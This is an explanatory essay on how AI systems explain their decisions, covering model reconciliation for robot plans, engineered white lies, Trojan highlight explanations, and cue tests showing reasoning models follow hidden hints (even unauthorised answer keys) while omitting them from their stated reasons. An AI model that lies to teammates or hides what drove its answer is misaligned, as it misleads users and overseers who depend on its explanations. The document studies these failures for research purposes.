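Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour left a weakness near the opposing king that allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

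Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is too small to be more than that. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers point out that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, since the researchers note in the 2023 version that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

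The researchers taught these concepts only by showing the grandmasters positions and moves, without names or descriptions. This is much like explaining a loan refusal by showing the applicant forty old applications. Grandmasters can learn this way because they have spent years studying example positions and can work out the idea behind a move for themselves.

### New words for machine concepts

A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts still has no easy way to mention it to anyone else. Schut and colleagues think the concepts would be difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would also fit many unrelated plans. Any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, so they suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

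In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining new words for models' concepts. (Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.) A word would let people ask about a concept, argue about it and refer to it again without going back to the examples.

But a new word takes effort to learn, as the experiments with alien diets showed, so it is worth introducing only if people will use it often. Loan officers might benefit from a name for a pattern they see every week, but an applicant who receives one letter would not.

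People also need some way to learn what the word means. Examples can teach part of the meaning, and links to familiar concepts can teach more. Schut and colleagues mapped how AlphaZero's concepts relate to ones that chess players already recognise, and linked the concept behind the bishop's detour to gaining space on the board. Such links show what a concept is related to but do not define it. A sensible test of a new word would be whether people who had learned it separately applied it to the same new cases. If they did not, they might mean different things by it.

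### What translation can lose

An explanation in familiar terms can be clear and true and still misdescribe how the system made its decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the trials run in the simulator, so they reveal a rule of the game, which is that walking into a skull is fatal. The explanation would be the same whether the program had reasoned about the skull or memorised a sequence of button presses.

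Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are sound only if the program acts in line with its own model of the game, and that if it does not, people may trust it more than they should. They think the explanations could still help a person and a program work out a plan together, because then it matters why one plan is better than another, not how the program arrived at it.

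That is enough for someone who wants to get past the skull, but not for a loan applicant who wants to know whether her ethnicity counted against her. The bank could do better by running the trials on the model that makes its lending decisions, but the answer could still only use the concepts on the list. Suppose the model decides by postcode, but postcode isn't on the list, and every approved application in the sample happens to come from someone with collateral. The search would report that approval requires collateral, which is clear and in everyday language, but wrong. If the search had found no explanation, the bank would at least have known that the list was incomplete.

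A classifier can also attach a familiar word to something slightly different from what the user means. An applicant may think of "stable income" as years in the same job, while the classifier has learned to detect regular monthly deposits. If she is self-employed and the bank tells her that her income is unstable, she may look for the wrong remedy. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want classifiers to reflect how the user understands a word. They think that this is fairly easy for everyday concepts, which people mostly agree on, but that specialised fields may need examples of their own.

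Choosing concepts because people can learn them may leave out the ones that matter most to the system. The AlphaZero study, for example, kept the concepts that were easiest to teach, so grandmasters could learn a great deal from them and still have a poor understanding of how AlphaZero plays.

The method for Montezuma's Revenge also makes the simplifying assumption that the person starts with no beliefs about how the game works. It would therefore give the same answer to a beginner who thinks the skull is harmless and to an experienced player who knows it is deadly but thinks there is room to walk past.

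## Fitting the explanation to what the listener already believes

How to customise an explanation depends partly on what the recipient already believes. Older planning programs mostly justified their plans using their own models of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a soliloquy and argue that it may satisfy an expert debugging the program, but not someone who pictures the task differently.

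In their method, the system has its own model of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. It also has an estimate of the recipient's mental model of the task, since she may be wrong about some of these. A plan that is optimal in the system's model may look wasteful or unworkable in the recipient's. Model reconciliation means correcting enough of the differences for the plan to make sense to her.

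The system could instead switch to the plan she expects, which would need no explanation. But that plan may be inefficient or impossible, for example if rubble blocks the route she has in mind.

### A robot that has to crouch

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. Before it moves, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so that the arm can rest on the base. To carry a block elsewhere, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down.

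The robot's operator thinks that it can move in any posture, so tucking looks like a wasted step. She is unaware of three facts:

- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The table works through every combination of these facts that she could learn, assuming that each action costs 1.

| What she has learned | Cheapest plan she can see | How the robot's plan looks to her |
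|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down (3) | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down (4) | Unworkable |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down (3) | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (5) | Unworkable |
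| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down (4) | Equal best |
| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Best |

An explanation is complete, in the sense used here, if the recipient can find no better plan once she has accepted it:

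C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Here π is the system's plan and M̂ is the recipient's mental model after the explanation. C(π, M̂) is what the plan would cost if M̂ were correct, and it is infinite if the plan would not work. C\*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. (In the study of the music recommender, completeness meant something else, namely how much of the system an explanation covered.)

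Conciseness means using few corrections. If each model is a list of facts, the number of corrections is

|M̂ Δ M_H|

where M_H is her mental model before the explanation, and Δ picks out the facts that appear on one list but not the other. The shortest explanation that is complete is called the minimally complete explanation.

A program can find this explanation by trying single corrections to M_H, then pairs, and so on. It runs a planner on each resulting model to check whether the system's plan is now optimal. To save time, it starts with facts about the actions in the system's plan and in the plan the recipient expected. For Fetch, the search finds one correction, "moving requires a tucked arm". Neither of the other facts is enough on its own.

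### When a further fact undoes the explanation

Suppose the operator accepts this explanation and later reads that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so she thinks the robot has to tuck and then crouch. The robot's plan now seems to be missing a step, so the explanation no longer works, even though everything she has learned is true.

Monotonicity rules this out. An explanation is monotonic if the plan stays optimal whatever further corrections she receives:

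C(π, M′) = C\*(M′) for every M′ such that (M̂ Δ M_H) ⊂ (M′ Δ M_H)

M′ is any mental model the listener could reach by learning more of the system's facts in addition to the explanation. The minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that is both complete and monotonic.

To find it, the program starts from the system's own model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. For Fetch, it can leave out either of the facts about moving, but not both, and it has to include the fact that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues give the explanation "tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso". The operator may still think the robot could have crouched without tucking its arm, but the plan will make sense even if she learns otherwise.

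The researchers also tried the method on standard planning problems, using mental models created by deleting facts at random. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections, and minimally monotonic ones needed three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so there was little to leave out.

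The search can be slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for each model it considers. On one block problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the full check with a few simple tests, such as whether the plan works and whether every action in it contributes. This version no longer guarantees completeness, and in two of the delivery problems it stopped after three corrections when five were needed.

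### What people make of these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In an imaginary search and rescue mission, a robot is inside a damaged building and a human commander is outside. The commander has the original map, but rubble has since blocked some paths and others have opened up.

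In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers told 12 participants to show that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations for themselves, but may not bother when the full list of differences is short and they have plenty of time.

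Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with another route's. Some left out changes that the commander could work out by watching. For instance, nobody needs to tell the commander that a corridor is clear if the robot has already driven down it.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a mistake and 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanations listed all the differences between the maps, only those relevant to the actions in the plan, or the minimum needed to show that the plan was best. The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. Most also found the explanations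 helpful and easy to understand.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly what participants believed about the building because they had supplied the maps. All three kinds of explanation used that knowledge, so the study doesn't show how much better a tailored explanation is than one written for a general audience.

The study also measured how much plan cost rises when the robot does what people expect. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that were already optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

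About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the plan was the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, and people cannot always see which route is best. This is a problem for the method, which assumes that the recipient can work out the best plan from whatever she believes, even though people can only take in so much. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting her name the plan she had in mind. The system then only has to show that its plan is at least as good as hers, which may take fewer corrections, although she may then ask about another plan.

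Counting corrections is also a crude measure of an explanation's quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, mentions a study in which users valued some corrections more than others, even though the theory treated them as equivalent.

### Estimating what the recipient believes

Outside an experiment, the system has to infer the recipient's mental model. A rescue robot can start from the building's original plans because the commander has them. Other systems can use past interactions or the recipient's question. If she asks why the robot didn't use the left-hand door, she presumably thinks the door is open. Watching how she does the job herself is less useful because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, it shows her own abilities rather than her beliefs about the robot's.

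A wrong estimate can make a true explanation misleading. Suppose Fetch's operator already knows that moving requires a lowered torso, but the system estimates that she doesn't. The system tells her that moving requires a tucked arm, and she concludes that the plan is missing a crouch. A monotonic explanation would have prevented this, since it works whether or not she knows the remaining facts. But it only protects against differences that the system has considered. If she also believes the robot must fold away its camera before moving, and the system has no record of this belief, even the monotonic explanation may fail.

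When the system knows which points of the listener's mental model are uncertain, it can look for an explanation that works however those points are settled. With k uncertain points there are 2ᵏ possible models, but Sreedharan and colleagues show that the system needs to check only two. The most permissive model has every uncertain point settled to make the goal as easy as possible to reach, and the strictest has them settled to make it as hard as possible. If the system's plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them, and if it is optimal in the most permissive model, no alternative can beat it in any of the others.

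Such an explanation may repeat what the recipient already knows. In one of the book's rescue examples, four doubtful points leave 16 possible mental models, and an explanation that covers them all needs three corrections, one of which tells the commander something she already knew, that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble. The book warns that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust, so it suggests that the system first ask what the person knows. If the commander says she already knows that a certain path has collapsed, the robot may not need to explain anything. Each question saves some explanation but takes up her time.

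If the system knows nothing about the recipient, it can treat her mental model as empty and explain everything the plan depends on. Sreedharan and colleagues think LIME, the method that fits a simple model around a single decision, is a special case of this. A bank writing to a new applicant is in a similar position, although it could ask her what she expected and why.

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, extend the approach beyond plans to any conclusion that follows from a set of statements. An explanation can add statements to the recipient's beliefs (E⁺) and remove others (E⁻), so that the conclusion follows:

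(K_H ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻ ⊨ φ

K_H is the set of things the listener believes, φ is the conclusion, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Suppose a loan applicant knows that the bank refuses people without collateral but thinks her car counts as collateral. The explanation would replace her belief that she has collateral with the statement that she has none. The refusal then follows from the rule she already knew.

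The extension handles uncertainty by giving a weight to each statement in the estimate of her beliefs. If a simple statement with weight w is the only one, its probability is eʷ / (1 + eʷ), which is 50% for a weight of 0 and about 88% for a weight of 2. The program looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable and conflicts as little as possible with what she probably believes. Between two ways to support the same conclusion, it would therefore tend to choose the one she finds less surprising. She may accept that explanation more easily, but it may also leave a firmly held mistake uncorrected.

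Vasileiou and colleagues point out that model reconciliation usually assumes the system's own model is correct. But an applicant who owns her house outright may be right about her collateral when the bank is wrong, in which case the bank's model needs correcting. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the recipient to use the explanation to argue for a change to the system's model.

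A system can also skip the mental model and learn from feedback which information makes people accept a plan. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues warn that this may produce explanations that satisfy users whether or not they are true. The same danger arises when developers train language models on people's preferences.

### White lies and convenient omissions

When the program searches for an explanation, it normally considers only corrections that bring the listener's mental model closer to its own. If the designers remove this restriction, it can also use statements that are false according to its own model, and some of these make shorter explanations.

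Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give the example of a rescuer taking a roundabout route through a building damaged by an earthquake. A teammate with an old map asks why she doesn't go through the door on the left. Rubble has blocked the way in several places, and she would have to list them all to justify her route. She could instead say, falsely, that the door itself is blocked, which takes one sentence and satisfies the teammate.

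A minimal explanation can mislead without containing anything false. If Fetch's operator learns only that the robot must tuck its arm to move, the plan makes sense to her because she still wrongly believes that torso height doesn't matter. If she later raises the torso to see over a table and then drives the robot away, it might topple. Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out, noting that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

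Monotonicity helps to separate harmless omissions from risky ones. If an explanation would still hold once the recipient learned what the system left out, it doesn't depend on her ignorance. But this applies only to the plan being explained, and the same gap in her knowledge could matter for the next plan.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 online workers what they thought of the lie about the door and other ways of misleading a teammate. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another imagined misleading a robot, and a third judged a robot that misled a human. The workers leaned towards accepting the lie, especially when it was told to a robot, which about 60% approved of. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, support dropped unless the teammate was a robot.

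Across all the scenarios, people tended to be either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. When the teammate was human, it made almost no difference whether the liar was a human or a robot.

The survey is weak evidence that people would accept white lies from machines. Respondents were told in the question that the lie served its purpose more effectively, which invites agreement. More importantly, they did not have to imagine being the person deceived. Support dropped when the lie would come to light, which suggests that people expected the victim to object.

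The main argument for white lies is that they could do some good. In an emergency, teammates may have little time or bandwidth, and a faster rescue could save lives. A machine may also have better information than the people it works with. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these lies with those in medicine, where doctors long believed that the whole truth could harm a patient's recovery. A text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient during treatment. Placebos, which have no active ingredient, can relieve symptoms partly because the patient trusts the doctor.

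Much of the case against such deception also comes from medicine. A patient cannot properly consent to a treatment if the doctor hides what it involves. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), an English case, a surgeon was liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The philosopher Sissela Bok warns that the harm accumulates, because each deception that becomes known makes people less willing to trust the next doctor, and placebos depend on that trust. Support for deceiving patients has fallen among both doctors and patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that a doctor's authority is meant to end when the patient recovers and can decide for herself again, while relationships between people and machines generally have no such end point.

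A liar also needs to predict what the lie will do, which is particularly hard with explanations because people use them for more than one decision. The teammate who is told that the left-hand door is blocked will mark it on the map, and may later send an injured person the long way round. Similarly, an applicant might be told "no collateral" because it is simpler than the several small factors that really decided her case. She may then spend months saving for an asset that makes no difference.

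The lie about the door may not be necessary. The researchers also asked about a truthful alternative, in which the rescuer says that the left and right sides of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. This is as short as the lie and also justifies her route. It was popular too, with only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate opposing it. But she came up with this summary afterwards, and she may not have thought about the building in those terms when she chose her route.

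## Soundness: whether the stated reason is the real one

A good justification for refusing a loan may not be why the loan was refused. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the decision was right, whether the explanation is convincing, and whether the stated reason is the real one.

Suppose the bank's rules require collateral and the applicant has none, but the bank's model refused her because of her postcode. The refusal is right by the bank's rules and "no collateral" is a convincing explanation, but it isn't why the model refused her. Now suppose she owns her house outright but the bank has lost the record, so the model did refuse her for lack of collateral. The decision is wrong and the explanation will seem absurd to her, but it is the real reason and tells her which mistake to contest.

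Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation seems to people, and "faithfulness" for how closely it matches what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who is shown a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

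### Why approval and good results are not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to test its faithfulness. Nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it matches the system's reasoning, because anyone who already understood the system wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing it with the reasons a sensible person would give doesn't help either, because a system's mistake may come from bad reasoning, which a faithful explanation would have to state.

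Researchers could instead measure whether the explanations help people do a task better. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case to show why this fails too. A program makes decisions about texts and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its decision is correct and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. A user who trusts the program only when the highlights look sensible will do very well, even though the highlights never show what the program relied on. Any explanations that tend to look more convincing when the program is right will improve users' results in this way.

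This limits what some of the earlier experiments can show. Sokoban players who read which precondition was missing finished in a third of the time taken by players who saw a saliency map. The sentence clearly helped them play, but it would have helped just as much if it had nothing to do with how any program reasons.

People can still help test faithfulness by changing an input, running the system again and checking whether the explanation mentions the input that changed the answer. They only have to read the explanation, and it doesn't matter whether they find it convincing.

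### How an accurate highlight can mislead

Some developers try to guarantee faithfulness by building the system in two parts, a selector that highlights some words in a text and a predictor that makes the decision from those words alone. The predictor therefore cannot have used any other part of the text.

A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), describes how this guarantee can be worthless. The selector can make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words to highlight, for example words near the start of the text for "yes" and near the end for "no". The predictor can then decode the decision and ignore what the words mean. The paper calls this a Trojan explanation.

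To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained another program to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one system that judged film reviews, the program guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. The positions therefore carried information that the predictor could have used, though this doesn't prove that it did.

The selector can also base its decision on one reason and pass on evidence for another. In the paper's example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is too short. The selector might base its verdict on the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", because the predictor will reach the same verdict from that word. A bank could do something similar with two clerks. The first rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but forwards only the page that shows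 she has no collateral. The second then refuses the loan, and the bank can truthfully say that he saw nothing else.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an account of a system's steps must be accurate, and that the steps must also do what people will think they do. An applicant who hears that the decision rested on one page will assume that nobody chose the page to get a refusal.

### How the cue test works

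A language model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to give the real reason, so researchers test these explanations by planting a cue, a piece of the input that can sway the answer. They compare how often the model gives a particular answer with and without the cue, then count how many of the explanations mention the cue. The numbers in the following example are invented.

1. **Ask without the cue.** A researcher gives a model 100 multiple-choice questions and picks one wrong option for each at random. The model chooses the picked option 6 times.
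2. **Ask with the cue.** She asks the same questions again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the picked option is correct. The model now chooses it 46 times, including the original 6.
3. **Read the explanations.** Of the 40 explanations for the answers that changed, 10 mention the professor.

The usual score is

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue ÷ all changed answers

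which is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 30 explanations give reasons drawn from the question itself, such as a fact about chemistry. But the model had the same question before the cue and chose a different answer, so those reasons were not enough to produce the new one.

Some answers may have changed by chance. If asking again without the cue moves 4 answers to the picked option, the cue probably accounts for about 36 of the 40 changes. At most 10 of those 36 explanations mention the cue, so at least 26 do not. If the cue had changed only 2 answers, the test would have provided almost no evidence about the explanations.

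*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, and cues that point to a wrong answer. A switch to the cued answer is then more likely to come from the cue than from the model's own errors. The paper also uses open-ended questions, because a model is much less likely to guess the cued answer by chance without a list of options.

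### What the tests have found

The cue test for chains of thought goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that they added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the correct answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern. The biases swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention these biases.

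Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt led them to, whereas developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, both usually left out the cues that changed their answers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought includes the real reason.

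Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the trained networks for others to run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of cue, and the cues changed 10,276 answers. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models did not reliably acknowledge the cue more often.

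The results also depended on how the chains of thought were judged. Young mainly used another language model, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For comparison, he ran a keyword search that counted any matching phrase as an acknowledgement, and he sent the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
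|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the professor's opinion swayed the answer, nearly all the chains of thought seem to have mentioned it, but the judge rated only about half as relying on it. The rest may have mentioned the opinion in passing and then presented the answer as the result of independent work. A letter refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode would mislead her in much the same way if it listed the postcode among her details but gave lack of collateral as the reason.

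Ordinary users may never open the chain of thought, so it matters more to them whether the final answer mentions the cue. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. But his prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so some final answers may have left out the cue because they gave few reasons at all.

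Developers had begun to doubt that the test would work on newer models. Anthropic reported in its release documents that its recent models rarely use such cues, which would leave too few changed answers to examine. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this with results from thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed cues that pointed to a wrong answer, although recent Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed the cues comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

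All thirty were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong cue than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap could come from models that detect a right cue and then solve the problem properly, but about 21 points remain when any mention of the cue counts as acknowledgement. Young describes a larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek R1 reported 94.6% of harmful cues and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a correct answer is a poor reason to trust the explanation that comes with it.

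The figures for the newest models need caution. Automated research software from Redwood Research ran the experiments, and the author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. OpenAI, Google and, for its latest models, Anthropic release only summaries of the chains of thought, so a summary may omit a cue that was in the original. The choice of judge also mattered. The experiments could not reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek R1, although an older model acting as judge gave a faithfulness score close to the original. A newer judge scored the same texts much higher. Differences between models scored by the same judge are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

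Cues can also come from outside the user's message. A bank's assistant might look up an applicant's file and find a note about what the branch manager prefers. Rajani (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on cues about people's preferences. All of them were less likely to acknowledge tailoring an answer when the preference came from a tool, such as a search, than when it came from the user's message. They were also less likely to acknowledge it when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

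Tests that use planted cues may overstate how often explanations fail in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, but at relatively low rates.

### What the test cannot show

The cue test can catch unfaithful explanations, but a good score doesn't prove that a model's explanations are faithful. A model that always mentions the professor may still omit an influence the researcher didn't think to plant, such as a postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg argue similarly that one counterexample is enough to fail any explanation method, while proving a method faithful could mean checking every possible input. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful explanations are for a given task or kind of input, and decide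 whether that is good enough to use.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test can also give false alarms. A model's calculation involves a vast number of influences at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. On their view, an explanation that doesn't mention a cue may only be incomplete.

To separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, they asked three small models each question 128 times and calculated how likely a batch of k explanations was to include at least one that mentioned the cue. If n answers followed the cue and c of their explanations mentioned it, the probability is

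1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that 8 answers follow the cue and 2 of the explanations mention it. A single explanation has a 25% chance of mentioning the cue, but a batch of four has a 79% chance of including one that does.

With a professor's opinion as the cue and batches of 16, this probability was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Larger batches hardly raised it when the cue was hidden in the question's data or in marks beside the options. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with batch size for the professor cue as a sign of incompleteness. They may be right about the model, but this does little to help an applicant who receives only one letter from the bank, even if one of the fifteen unsent letters would have mentioned her postcode.

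They also applied other tests to the explanations that did not mention the cue. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of these explanations, and in one setting for 60%, so the text was evidently contributing to those answers. They also found that a cue can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it.

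*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes one way this could work. As a model writes, it keeps choosing which consideration to bring up next, and a hidden cue can slightly influence each choice. A model biased against a postcode might write that a loan applicant changed jobs last year and has modest savings, but never mention her perfect repayment record. Each sentence would be true and would help produce the refusal. A reader looking for a false statement or a gap in the logic would find neither, because the postcode only affected which facts the model mentioned.

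Whether an omission matters depends on what the recipient wants to know. A developer studying how the model works can treat an incomplete explanation as a partial record, but someone who asks whether her postcode counted against her needs the one fact it leaves out.

Looking inside the network could sometimes show whether the stated reason is the real one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for following a calculation through a model, can distinguish genuine working from rationalisation. But it is laborious and handles only one example at a time. The paper also cites evidence that a model can take a shortcut to an answer and work through the steps in parallel. The written steps would then be only part of the real reason.

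### Do chains of thought mean what they seem to?

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, surveyed papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 16 of 42 in medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented it as a way to interpret the model.

Kambhampati's research group doubts that a chain of thought has to mean anything to a reader. This is hard to test in ordinary language because nobody can define exactly what a correct chain of thought looks like. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small language models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a standard search program's running record of the squares it considered and the squares it finished with. A checker could replay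 a trace and reject it if, for example, the search explored a wall.

After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, a model given only the correct paths solved 10% of new ones, while a model also given the traces solved 80%. The researchers then shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze. The table shows how models did on new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

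| | Mazes without loops: solved | Valid traces among these | Cave-like mazes: solved | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Trained on other mazes' traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

Models that wrote irrelevant traces did as well as the others or better. Further training that rewarded only correct paths made the models better at solving these mazes but did not reliably improve their traces. Of the two models trained on correct traces, the one for mazes without loops wrote valid traces about as often as before. The one for cave-like mazes solved 89% of them, up from 56%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

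This shows that a trace can improve a model's answers without describing the problem at hand. It doesn't show that the same is true of DeepSeek R1, which learned from human writing, not from shuffled records. The researchers found broadly similar results when they trained a larger, ready-made language model on the mazes, but that model too had learned to write irrelevant traces because they gave it such traces to copy.

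The group makes a broader argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper first written in 2025. They object to treating the "aha" in a chain of thought as a sudden realisation, because the only change for the model's next step is one more word in the text. They accept that some passages may happen to be interpretable, but they don't think users can rely on this. In a study by the group, people who couldn't check answers for themselves trusted them more when also shown the chain of thought or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were right.

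They advise people to verify the answer and ignore the trace. This works for a path through a maze, but it helps a loan applicant less, because checking whether the refusal was correct doesn't tell her why the bank refused her.

The main reply is that chains of thought are informative when a model can't do the task without them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a simple cue in a single step without needing to write about it, but a complicated cue takes several steps, and the model has to write down their results.

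To test this, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and gave them a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, so the models had little chance of guessing them. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was an email giving the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

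The researchers collected 21,272 chains of thought for clues that the models couldn't use without writing out steps. Only three plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. A separate language model, which wasn't shown the clues, judged from the chain of thought whether a model had used one. It was right in 99.3% of the cases where a model had and 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't.

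METR's standard is more lenient than the one in the cue test. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model gives a false source for the calculation but still shows it, so the explanation passes. That may be enough for a safety researcher looking for signs of misconduct. METR's researchers also used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because the models often ignored them otherwise.

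Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports a similar pattern across 11 models from six developers. The models often followed simple cues without disclosing them, but seldom did this when the cues required calculation. Even on hard tasks, though, a model may do some reasoning that it never writes down. Evidence that it needs its chain of thought doesn't rule this out, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out.

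The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they study different situations. METR's evidence is encouraging for anyone monitoring a model for complicated schemes. But a postcode is a very simple cue, and a model can mark an applicant down for it without reasoning in writing. Her case is therefore of the kind where chains of thought are least dependable.

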